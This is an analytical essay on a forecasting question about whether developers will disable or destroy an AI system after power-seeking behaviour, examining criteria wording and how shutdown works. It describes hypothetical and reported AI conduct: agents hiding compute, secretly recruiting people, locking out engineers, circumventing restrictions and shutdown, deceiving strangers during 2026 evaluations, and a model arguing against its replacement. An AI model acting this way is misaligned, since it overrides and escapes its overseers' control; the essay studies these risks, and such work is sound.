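# When developers disable power-seeking AI systems: defining, judging and forecasting the event

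## The forecasting question and where it came from

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published 75 questions about the risk from AI. One of them, ZA50 (hereafter "the FRI question"), asks whether by 2050 the developers of an expensive AI system will try to disable or destroy it after it has shown power-seeking behaviour. Power-seeking behaviour means acts by which a system gains resources, access, influence or freedom from control, such as taking over a bank account or copying itself. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) gives the full criteria and describes the study that produced them.

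An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the values of a very large number of internal parameters, called weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy can run it. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a task. One set of weights can run thousands of agents at once. Stopping an agent is therefore like closing a program, while destroying a model means deleting every copy of its weights. The FRI question uses only the phrase "AI system", which could mean an agent or a model.

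### Why an AI system might seek power

The worry about power-seeking AI starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal, including money, computing power, access to other machines and not being switched off. A system that plans well may therefore pursue them whatever its goal is. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known full argument on it in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He contrasts plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage is terrible but passive, with a capable system that has the wrong objectives, which would work against the people trying to contain it.

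His argument has six steps, all set before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform people at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power would get them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building ones that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
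4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth as a yardstick.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, so the chance that all six steps happen is the product of the six probabilities. Carlsmith first put this chance at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%.

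In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows agents will pursue it, least of all to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad (2024) had already made this point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, against mathematical results meant to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power.

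Someone who agrees with either Carlsmith or Thorstad could still expect the FRI question to resolve as yes. It requires only one listed act by one system, with no minimum damage, which is a much lower bar than Carlsmith's fourth step. Thorstad's objection applies mainly to the fifth step, which concerns whether small grabs for resources or access would ever scale up. The two would disagree much more about the event's significance than about whether it has happened.

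In the results, FRI's team labels the question a "warning shot", a term that appears in neither the question's criteria nor the idea it grew from. The term usually means an incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough that people could act on it. The people FRI interviewed used it loosely. One had in mind an AI disaster so bad that the United States, China and others coordinate closely in response. Another pictured deceptive systems causing costly problems, with little political interest in dealing with them. A third described an AI system locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, followed by a feeble response. All three examples involve real harm, which the FRI question does not require.

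### How FRI made the question

A forecasting question must be possible to settle eventually. "Will AI become dangerous?" fails because two people could watch the same events and answer differently. Forecasters therefore write criteria: a deadline, thresholds, and a description of what would count. To resolve a question is to settle it as yes or no under those criteria, and turning a loose idea into such a question is called operationalisation. This usually sacrifices something, because a threshold that is easy to check may miss the point, and wording that captures the point may leave people arguing in 2050 about whether it applies.

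In a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI tried to find better forecasting questions. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which FRI defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 people with AI as a proximate cause. Nobody can learn the answer in time to use it, so the researchers looked for earlier events that would shift a well-informed person's estimate of the risk.

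The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate short-term prediction. Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction and then proposed events, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. FRI calls the resulting chain of events a conditional tree. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

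FRI's team, rather than the experts, did most of the work of writing the criteria. A team member drafted several versions of each question, looked for cases in which a version would resolve as yes or no for the wrong reason, and took comments from colleagues. The interviewer had the final say, and the interviewee could send feedback. The team tried to keep as much of the original idea as possible while making the question informative, if need be by moving thresholds or dropping conditions that made a yes or a no too certain. McCaslin and colleagues add that interviewees leaned towards dramatic, improbable events and that the team sometimes adjusted questions to make them likelier. They do not list ZA50 among the adjusted questions, but it has seven alternative triggers, any one of which is enough, so it is easier to satisfy than the phrase it started from.

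The interviews yielded 75 questions, some of which overlapped and some of which FRI never finished writing. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction from AI, rated them, spending about a minute on each. Five of FRI's colleagues and collaborators stood in for the worried experts in this round, but the questions they favoured turned out not to be the ones that actual experts found more informative. ZA50 advanced because the superforecasters rated it highest among questions for the years after 2030, so its selection did not depend on the stand-ins.

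The main survey included 13 questions, 11 of FRI's own and two popular ones from a public platform for comparison. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven separately recruited concerned experts each answered a random subset of three or six questions, so ZA50 received only five expert ratings.

The ratings measure value of information, or how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Write U for extinction and c for the earlier event. Each person gave P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the last being the probability of extinction if the event happens. The probability of extinction if it does not happen follows from those three:

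P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

Take someone who puts extinction at 1%, the event at 50%, and extinction given the event at 1.5%. That person is committed to 0.5% if the event never comes. Value of information is then the average size of the two shifts, weighted by how likely each is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compare people with very different starting points, FRI divides each person's result by the most they could learn from any answer. A startling event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does a likely event that wouldn't change anyone's mind.

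The study is fairly useful as a source of well-made questions but of very little use as a survey of opinion. FRI found its interviewees through its own contacts and recommendations from its funders, and McCaslin and colleagues say they don't expect the group to represent AI experts or anyone else. The group leaned towards alarm, with 13 of the 21 experts putting the chance of extinction by 2100 above 10%, while the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had put it at 3%. The raters were worried experts and doubtful superforecasters, so a difference between the two groups could reflect their views on AI, their skill at forecasting or their professional background. With five or eight people per question, one unusual answer can also move an average a long way.

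The study shows that the subject had been neglected. FRI collected 265 AI questions from public forecasting platforms and found only two about systems that seek power or deceive.

### From a one-line idea to a public question

ZA50 began as a note from a single interview that read "Power-seeking behavior: conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system". The letters identify the interviewee and the number is the year. The same person's ideas for earlier dates included an AI that could do well enough in college to enter a profession, and a state-level "space race" in AI.

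FRI's writers turned the note into a question that resolves as yes if, by 2050, AI developers attempt to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation, which cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system displays at least one of seven behaviours. It makes no difference whether the developers act by choice or because a regulator compels them. The system must have done one of these things autonomously:

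- requisitioned a large amount of computing resources
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet
- attempted to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or of a manufacturing plant
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons or weapons systems
- taken steps to propagate itself, or to get round attempts by its developers or users to curtail what it does
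- engaged in hacking or cyber attacks

The $5 million minimum excludes student projects and small research models. Any leading company's main model easily exceeds it. For comparison, FRI cites an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, cost $35 million to train.

Unlike several other questions in the set, ZA50 has no panel of experts to make the difficult judgements. Its criteria do not specify who decides, so "large", "autonomously" and "attempt" mean whatever a reasonable reader takes them to mean.

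Shorter versions of the question then circulated. The report contains a long summary of it and a one-line summary in a table of results. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the long summary when it announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also posted the question on two public forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, under the title *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* The wordings differ in ways that could change the answer.

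| Version | Link between behaviour and response | Response | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewee's note | conflicts "cause" the shutdown | a shutdown | no list |
| Full criteria | response comes "after" the behaviour | developers attempt to disable or destroy the system, by choice or under compulsion | seven, each done autonomously |
| Long summary | "after" | developers "must attempt" it | seven, as examples |
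| One-line summary | "after" | developers "shut down" the system | three, then "etc." |
| Title on the platforms | "due to" | a shutdown, by nobody in particular | no list |

The change from "cause" to "after" matters most. Suppose a company's model tries to manipulate a user in 2027, and in 2030 the company switches the model off because a newer one is cheaper to run. If a routine retirement counts as disabling, this case meets the literal criteria. It would not count under the interviewee's note or the platforms' title, because the manipulation had nothing to do with the decision. Companies retire most of their models sooner or later, so on the literal reading the second half of the question would usually be met once the first half had happened. That can't be what the interviewee meant by a conflict that makes you shut a system down. The better reading is that the behaviour has to be a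 real part of the developer's reason. Still, the criteria settle a forecasting question, and these use the word "after", so an incident that passes only on the literal reading should be recorded as a disputed yes.

"Must", by contrast, makes the question sound narrower than it is. It suggests that developers act because they have no choice, but the criteria expressly allow for voluntary action, such as a company switching a system off as a precaution.

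The long summary also changes the list of behaviours. It turns the seven fixed items into examples, drops "autonomously", widens computing resources to "significant resources", and leaves out circumventing the developers' control. Someone who read only the summary could decide that a system that disabled its own monitoring doesn't count, although the full criteria explicitly include that behaviour.

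The title describes a successful shutdown, but the criteria also count a failed attempt. If a system had copied itself somewhere out of reach and its developer tried and failed to delete it, the FRI question would resolve as yes. The criteria do require the developer to act, whereas the title would also cover a shutdown by a government or a cloud provider.

Manifold adds one condition, that credible sources report the attempt. This is sensible, since a developer could delete a misbehaving system without the public ever knowing. However, a secret shutdown would count under FRI's text but not under Manifold's.

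Because of these differences, the probabilities from FRI and the two platforms, which fall between 38% and 70%, may be forecasts of slightly different events. FRI's raters worked from detailed criteria, while visitors to the platforms see the causal title first.

### Two tests

The criteria divide into two tests that need different kinds of evidence. The behaviour test is whether the system autonomously did something on the list. Logs, incident reports and safety evaluation results are relevant evidence for this. The response test is whether the developer then tried to disable or destroy the system, and the evidence is what the company did with its running agents and weights, and why. The $5 million floor and the requirement that the developer built the system belong to the response test, because they determine whose actions count and against which systems.

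An incident can pass one test and fail the other. A company might report that its model tried to copy itself during an evaluation, then add some safeguards and keep selling it. Another might withdraw a model because of its running costs, though it had never done anything on the list. The same system must also pass both tests, which is hard to judge when a thousand agents share one set of weights and the developer stops the agents but keeps the weights.

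## Which behaviours count as power-seeking

The behaviour test lists seven acts, each preceded by the word "autonomously" and none of them defined. Read literally, the list covers much ordinary business software, because it doesn't distinguish between what a system took and what somebody gave it. It also misses some systems that are plainly seeking power, because it leaves out some routes to power. Invented cases show both faults more clearly than real ones, because nobody has a stake in how they are judged.

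### The list, item by item

The item on computing power covers requests through the proper channels as well as theft, because to requisition something is to demand it formally. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to train a speech recogniser by Friday, and the agent books 2,000 processors through the company's normal system and within the team's budget. Nobody would call this power-seeking, although the requisition is large. Another agent diverts eight of a company's 20,000 processors, keeps them out of the billing records for a month, and uses them for something nobody asked for. The item is meant to identify this kind of behaviour, but eight processors out of 20,000 is hardly "a large amount".

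Manipulation usually means getting people to act through deceit or pressure instead of honest reasons. An attempt is enough to meet this criterion, so a booking agent meets it by falsely telling a restaurant that it's the customer's birthday to get a better table. The waiter has to count as acting on the agent's behalf even though the table is for the customer, because nearly everything an agent does is for somebody, and a stricter reading would exclude almost every case. Besides counting minor lies like this one, the criterion can miss an agent that gains influence honestly. Suppose an agent offers a freelancer $500 from a project budget to sign contracts for it, truthfully explains what it is and what the contracts are for, and he accepts. The agent doesn't meet the criterion because it manipulated no one, even though it now has a representative whom nobody at the company knows about.

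The item on infrastructure and factories can cover authorised work, although its verb, "infiltrates", at least suggests that the system was unwelcome. If a power company pays a security firm to find security flaws in its control room and the firm's AI agent gets in, the agent has infiltrated infrastructure at the owner's request. The item on hacking has this problem more often, because developers routinely set their models hacking exercises, and a model that completes one has engaged in hacking.

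Both items also leave out agents that misuse access they were given instead of breaking in. For example, a water company gives an agent control of its pumps to save electricity, and the agent locks the engineers out so that they can't undo its settings. In another case, a support agent with an administrator's password reads the directors' emails to find out when they plan to replace it.

The definition covers acquiring weapons, seizing control of them and interfering with them. "Acquiring" is very broad, since an agent that manages an army's stores acquires weapons whenever it reorders rifles from an approved supplier. Governments may deliberately give AI a much larger role than that, and another of FRI's questions (HB30) is about whether nuclear powers will build AI into their launch process. But an agent that secretly buys the separate ingredients of a bomb hasn't acquired a weapon until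 someone puts them together.

The item on self-propagation combines two behaviours, copying itself and getting round attempts to curtail it, and "takes steps" sets a low bar for both. An agent that starts extra copies of itself when traffic to an online shop rises, as many companies configure their software to do, has taken steps to propagate itself. Only attempts by developers or end users to curtail the agent count. If a cloud company notices strange traffic and tries to slow an agent down, an agent that disguises its traffic to get round the limit does not meet the curtailment part of the item, because the cloud company is neither its developer nor an end user.

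The items also differ, for no obvious reason, in whether a failed attempt counts. Attempting manipulation or taking steps towards self-copying is enough, but the system has to succeed in opening the account, entering the control system or acquiring the weapon.

### Bank accounts and the missing word

The remaining item, opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet, needs the most care, because people now deliberately give agents this power. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme for letting AI agents pay with a customer's card, and the crypto exchange Coinbase offers developers tools for giving an agent its own wallet. An agent that spends on a customer's card arguably uses the account without controlling it. Control of a crypto wallet is less debatable, because a wallet is essentially a secret number, called a private key, and whoever holds the key can spend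 the money. An agent can generate a key in a fraction of a second without asking a bank or anyone else, so opening a wallet is probably the easiest act on the list.

FRI's own question set treats purchasing by AI as ordinary commerce. McCaslin and colleagues include a question called "Autonomous purchasing" (EX30), which grew from an interviewee's idea about AI buying flights or managing company inventories. It resolves as yes if any one of three things happens by 2030:

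- an executive at a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue states that AI systems autonomously perform at least 40% of its purchasing
- companies in the S&P 500 complete on average 10% of their purchasing through AI without direct human involvement
- AI products that make complex purchasing decisions reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users

The sceptical superforecasters found this question nearly useless as a guide to extinction risk. It came 20th of 23 in the ranking, while the FRI question came fourth. Yet an agent doing what EX30 describes could easily meet the wallet item in the process.

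Suppose a wholesaler's finance director tells a purchasing agent to open an account in Poland to pay a new supplier, and the agent fills in the forms. The agent has autonomously opened a bank account. If the developer later retires the model to save money, this could count as a yes under the literal reading of "after", even though nothing went wrong. An agent that runs a shop's promotions and issues itself $40,000 in gift cards has money that nobody meant it to have, but it has no bank account or crypto wallet.

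Adding the word "unauthorised" would fix the Polish case, but it appears in neither FRI's criteria nor the version on Manifold. This looks like an oversight, because FRI includes similar conditions in other questions. One about damage by AI (ZD40) covers only damage that the groups who designed or deployed the system did not intend. Another, about AI causing more than a million deaths (CX50), excludes deaths that the people nominally in control intended. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, likewise includes a question about a new model sending "unauthorized copies of itself" across the internet.

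The interviewee who proposed the idea behind ZA50 also had conflicts in mind, and an agent that opens an account when told to is not in conflict with anyone. ZA50 is therefore better read as requiring an unauthorised act. An authorised act followed by a shutdown belongs with the disputed cases.

Permission also needs a definition. It can come from the developer or whoever the agent is working for, and it covers particular acts, not everything the agent's access makes possible. In cyber tests in 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access, but nobody had authorised an agent to invent online identities and press a stranger to accept malicious code, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary on that summer's incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Permission that an agent obtains by lying shouldn't count.

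This condition excludes some ways an AI system could gain power. If a company gives an agent open-ended authority over its money and stops checking, the agent could accumulate a great deal of power without doing anything unauthorised. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier report from the same think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) distinguish losing control *to* AI, where people gradually surrender it, from losing control *of* AI, where a system bypasses the measures meant to contain it. A test that requires unauthorised acts would exclude nearly all cases of the first kind. That is acceptable for the FRI question, because a developer who is content to hand over control has little reason to disable the system.

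### How other people have drawn the line

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list the signs that would worry them, called indicators, and then record documented cases, called indications. The report has seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
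- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an objective that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, where good behaviour gradually decays in use

FRI's items on computing power, accounts and hacking mostly fall under unauthorised resource acquisition, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define as autonomous efforts to get external resources beyond authorised boundaries. Their examples include acquiring higher permissions and recruiting human help, so the category would include the agent that hired the freelancer but not the agent with the Polish bank account. It handles both cases better than FRI's wording. They have no separate category for weapons. FRI's list has no counterpart to their categories of goal misgeneralisation and drift, and doesn't need one, because these describe how a system comes to misbehave, not what it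 gains.

"Loss of control", the term these categories serve, should not replace the list. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use it for a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what a system does. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly defines it by a failure of human oversight. An agent that opens a secret account but stops when its developer tells it to has sought power, even though its developer never lost control. The term's meaning also isn't settled. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) opens with the complaint that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of it.

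Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* covers only part of one item on FRI's list, but defines it much more carefully. The question was whether, before the end of 2024, an AI system would be known to have autonomously taken concrete steps to resist shutdown in the real world. It resolved as no. The question's creator promised to use their own judgement and gave examples of what would and wouldn't count. A consumer drone that flies off because it has learned that its owner plans to switch it off would count. So would a chatbot that, in normal use, tricks a researcher into running malicious code that prevents its removal. A chatbot that begs its user not to end the conversation would not, since anyone can ignore it. Rumours on Twitter wouldn't be enough evidence, but about 90% certainty would be.

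FRI's own question on deception, ZD30, shows a different way of settling hard cases. The interviewee imagined a deployed system doing something bad or deceptive, after which "fault analysis says it wasn't a mistake". FRI's writers gave this three routes to a yes by 2030:

1. A system from one of the top three AI companies does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or a regulator reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively.
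2. Such a system does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
3. A top company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deception, or something equivalent.

Unlike ZA50, the first two routes include a condition about what the designers intended and specify who makes the judgement. The third route does neither, and a company could satisfy it by publishing the result of a laboratory experiment. None of the three routes requires deployment, which was part of the interviewee's idea.

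### When a person set the goal

If "autonomously" meant that no human set the goal, almost nothing would count as AI power-seeking, because somebody always gives an agent its task. The word could instead mean only that no human approved each step. FRI seems to use it that way in EX30, where the test for S&P 500 companies is purchasing without direct human involvement. But that reading would count a case in which a thief tells an agent to steal from a hospital's accounts and leaves it to work unsupervised, even though the thief is the one seeking power and the agent is his tool.

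The sensible reading lies between these. A person may set the goal, but the listed act counts only if the system chose it without being asked to do it. If testers tell an agent to break into one machine and it also breaks into another company's, the testers chose the first break-in and the agent chose the second. A user who writes "do whatever it takes" hasn't asked for a bank robbery, so if the system commits one, that should still count as the system's choice.

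This makes the prompt, the written instructions given to the system, the most important piece of evidence. After the 2026 incidents, the Institute for Security and Technology asked for more openness about the contents of the evaluation prompts, so that outsiders could distinguish the models' own behaviour from the effects of limits that humans had specified badly.

Manifold goes further and excludes any resistance that researchers set out to elicit. This is too strict for the FRI question, because giving a system a reason and an opportunity to copy itself is not the same as telling it to. How hard the researchers pushed still matters. If they told the system to pursue a goal at all costs and left copying itself as the only way to reach it, they came close to asking for the copy.

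### Tests and simulations

The system must "display" one of the behaviours, which it can do in a test, but several of the behaviours involve things that must be real. An agent that opens an account at a simulated bank hasn't opened a bank account, and one that lies to a fictional manager hasn't tried to manipulate a human. Steps to evade control are harder to classify, because a system might disable a real monitoring program during an otherwise simulated exercise.

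If pure simulations count, existing evidence already largely satisfies the behaviour test, and whether the event has occurred depends on the response test. In early 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues listed evidence from experiments and deployed systems that AI systems can copy their weights to external servers, delete successor models and circumvent shutdown mechanisms.

There is a good argument for counting actions in simulated environments anyway. A system that robs a pretend bank, with no sign that it has recognised the pretence, may be better evidence of its future conduct than one that robs a real bank after concluding that its surroundings are staged. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a case similar to the second, in which a model reasoned that an action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.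 However, the FRI question is about an event in the world, and robbing a pretend bank causes no real loss.

The best rule is to count an act if it reached a real person, account or machine outside the test, or disabled a real safeguard, whatever the system's reasoning was. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, which run from 0 to 5, work in roughly this way. Level 1 is for behaviour that appears only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. In August 2026 the institute assigned Level 2 to a group of evaluations in which agents had acted against real systems. Under FRI's existing text, a purely simulated act followed by a shutdown would also count, though that answer is disputed.

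### How much is "a large amount"

Only the item on computing power has a size threshold, and that threshold has no unit. A fixed number of processors would become outdated, since the question runs until 2050. A share of the developer's total would stay meaningful for longer, but the largest companies own so many processors that an agent could take less than 1% of them and still run a great many copies of itself.

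Money is easier to check, and ZD30's threshold of $10,000, in 2022 dollars, is adequate. FRI compares it with the roughly $14,000 that a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer, so it is a sum that an ordinary business would notice and record. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for one processor, $10,000 buys 5,000 hours, or eight processors for 26 days. The agent that hid eight processors for a month would therefore just exceed the threshold.

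A price threshold isn't enough by itself, because a small model can run on cheap equipment. Any amount of resources that lets a system keep a copy of itself running where its developer can't see it should also count as large. If the definition requires the act to be unauthorised, the threshold matters much less and mainly excludes trivial cases, such as a job that overruns by an hour.

### Act or motive

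None of the seven items refers to why the system acted. Only the label above them, "power-seeking", implies a purpose, and FRI put it in quotation marks. Other definitions are stricter. Manifold required evidence pointing specifically to resistance, so a military drone that attacked its operator for unknown reasons would not have counted.

Requiring proof that a system wanted power would be a mistake, partly because motives are hard to determine. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include concealed reasoning among the behaviours that researchers have already documented. The more important reason is that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that systems will seek power as a means to other goals. The Institute for Security and Technology judged that the agents in the 2026 incidents were focused on completing a task, or appearing to complete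 it, and not on any broader goal. It still rightly classified their actions as unauthorised resource acquisition. If behaviour were excluded because the system was only trying to finish a task, most of what worries Carlsmith could never count as power-seeking.

To count as power-seeking, an act must still have served something the system was doing, even if that was only the task a user had set. Otherwise a bug would count, such as a faulty loop that makes an agent start 10,000 copies of itself. Trying a second route after the first one fails is good evidence of purpose, and so is hiding the result, since accidents don't usually involve concealment.

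### A better behaviour clause

With these choices made, the behaviour clause could read as follows.

*The system did one of the acts below, or made an attempt that had a real chance of success. Neither its developer nor the person or organisation it was working for had asked for the act or knowingly permitted it. The act served something the system was doing and was not a malfunction. It affected a real person, account, machine or safeguard, and not only a simulated one. A panel with access to the prompts and logs decides disputed cases.*

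- *It took computing power worth at least $10,000 in 2022 dollars, or enough to keep a copy of itself running out of its developer's sight.*
- *It opened or took control of a bank account, a crypto wallet or anything else that stores money.*
- *It used deceit, pressure or payment to get a person to give it money, access or authority, or to leave it unsupervised.*
- *It entered the control system of infrastructure or a factory, or exceeded its permission inside one.*
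- *It acquired, took control of or interfered with weapons, or gathered the materials for one.*
- *It copied itself, or got round an attempt to limit or stop it by anyone entitled to do so.*
- *It broke into or attacked a computer system, or used access it already had in ways its permission didn't cover.*

The sentence about permission replaces "autonomously" and excludes six of the seven invented cases that wrongly counted, from the 2,000 processors to the hacking exercise. It doesn't exclude the birthday lie, because the customer never asked the agent to lie, so manipulation now counts only if it involves a gain in money, access, authority or freedom from supervision. The word "knowingly" means that permission the agent got by deceit doesn't count.

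Treating attempts the same way in every item removes an odd inconsistency between items. The requirement that an attempt have a real chance of success, which comes from Manifold's shutdown question, excludes a chatbot that merely begs. The sentence on malfunction excludes a faulty loop without requiring that the system desire power. The sentence on real effects means a laboratory simulation alone does not satisfy the test.

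The changes to the individual items bring in the cases that wrongly failed.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A sum of money, or enough to run a copy, in place of "a large amount" | Eight hidden processors are a tiny share of a big company's stock but still a serious theft |
| "Anything else that stores money" | An agent can hold $40,000 in gift cards without an account or a wallet |
| "Payment" beside deceit and pressure | An agent can recruit a person honestly and in secret |
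| "Exceeded its permission" and "access it already had" | An insider doesn't need to break in |
| "Gathered the materials" | The danger begins before anyone assembles the weapon |
| "Anyone entitled to do so" | Cloud companies may have to stop a system too |

The wording on insiders is the riskiest part, because agents often stray a little from their instructions and someone has to decide when straying becomes an attempt to gain access. This is one reason for the panel. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a similar "resolution council" to make subjective decisions where no outside source could settle a question. Such a panel would depend on records from developers, who may not want to share them after an embarrassing incident.

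The redraft has a narrower rule on permission than FRI's text but is wider in almost every other respect. Authorised uses of accounts and computing power are far more common than secret ones, so the narrower rule would probably make a yes on the behaviour test less likely. Forecasters' probabilities for the original wording therefore don't apply to the redraft.

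## What counts as disabling or destroying a system

A developer's response to a misbehaving system can range from closing a single program to erasing the model behind it. The FRI question doesn't define "disable" or "destroy", and which of these responses count depends most on whether "AI system" means the agent that misbehaved or the model it was running on.

The $5 million floor suggests that "system" means the model rather than a single agent, since training the weights can cost many millions, while starting an agent takes seconds and costs very little. If a developer shuts down one agent while thousands of others keep running on the same weights, the model still works.

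Counting agents as systems would also make the response test far too easy to pass, because companies routinely stop agents. OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity that its monitoring flags unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A company with a rule like this will stop many agents, including some that have done nothing wrong.

Destroying a model means deleting its weights, so "disable" must cover something short of deletion, or the criteria wouldn't need both words. A response can count even if the developer could easily reverse it, just as a car with its battery removed is disabled even though anyone could put the battery back. On a strict reading, disabling a model means stopping all ordinary use of it, including by the developer's own staff, for longer than a brief interruption. On a loose reading, stopping some of the agents or cutting off some of the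 users is enough.

### Eight responses, from mild to severe

The times in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the developer wants the system back.

| Response | What still exists | Time to reverse | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | The weights and every other agent | Minutes | Neither | Disables |
| Revoke its credentials | The weights and the agent, which may keep running | Minutes | Neither | Disables, if the agent can't do its work |
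| Halt a training run | Saved copies of the unfinished weights | Hours or days | Disables only if those copies also go out of use | Disables |
| Withdraw a model from internal use | The weights and any service to customers | Hours | Disables only if no customers have it | Disables |
| Withdraw it from customers | The weights and any internal use | Hours or days | Disables only if staff stop using it too | Disables |
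| Cancel a release | The weights and any internal use | Days or weeks | Neither | Doubtful, since nothing that was running stops |
| Retire a model | The weights, and sometimes limited access | Days | Disables if all access ends | Disables if most access ends |
| Delete the weights | Logs, and any other models made from it | Never, except by training a new model | Destroys | Destroys |

The order is approximate. Withdrawing a model from internal use ends all use of it if it was never released, which is more severe than taking a released model away from customers while the developer's staff keep using it.

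Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems. Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can remove one agent's access without affecting the rest. This works less well on a persistent agent. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that one of its models often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

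Halting a training run is easy to reverse because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the latest one. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports one such halt, a two-week pause in one kind of training at OpenAI in 2026.

A developer can retire a model without disabling it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model, and software developers can apply for access. Opus 3 therefore doesn't count as disabled on either reading. Anyone resolving the FRI question has to find out who can still run a model, whatever the company calls the change.

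Repairs are harder to classify. Suppose a model opens a crypto wallet without permission. Its developer takes it offline for two days, trains it not to do this, and releases the new version under the same name. The old weights never run again, so on a literal reading the developer has disabled the old system, but then every update would count as disabling the version it replaces. The same problem arises when a developer discards the latest weights from a training run and resumes from an earlier copy, since this literally destroys a version of the model.

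Both cases are better treated as repairs, because a nearly identical model is soon back in use. Requiring at least 30 days out of use would separate most repairs from real shutdowns. The number is arbitrary, but a developer that goes without a model for a month gives up considerably more than it would for a quick fix.

### Why developers keep the weights

Developers have little reason to delete a finished model, because deletion saves almost no money. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Most of the expense comes from keeping a model available to users. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A developer that switches a model off but keeps the file therefore gets nearly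 all the savings and can still turn the model back on.

In that document, published in November 2025, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and every model it puts into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make old models available again. It also says that researchers can still learn a lot from them, especially by comparing them with newer ones, that some users value particular models, and, more speculatively, that models might have morally relevant preferences.

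Anthropic's other reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to prevent the replacement. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise ends if the company ceases to exist, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights. The promise also doesn't cover a model that misbehaves in training or early tests, before any release or significant internal use, so Anthropic could delete such a model without breaking it.

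A model caught misbehaving is unusually valuable for research. Logs record what an agent did on one occasion. With the weights, researchers can put the model in the same situation hundreds of times to see how often it repeats the behaviour, then change the instructions one by one to find out which of them matter. They can look inside the model for signs that would have given an earlier warning, and test whether further training removes the behaviour or only makes it rarer. A developer that deletes the weights can no longer do any of this, and its next model, probably trained in much the same way, may have the same fault.

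Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them, and prevents less cautious managers from one day restarting the model. Those risks might outweigh the research value of the weights if the model is extremely dangerous. But if it only hid a wallet or copied a file, keeping the weights on a machine with no network connection should be enough. Nearly every plausible yes on the FRI question therefore depends on "disable" rather than "destroy".

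### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer disable the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it without the developer's permission or computers. The developer can close its own service, take down the download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. In its advice to businesses, Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* also distinguishes between stopping one's own AI service and stopping every copy of a model elsewhere.

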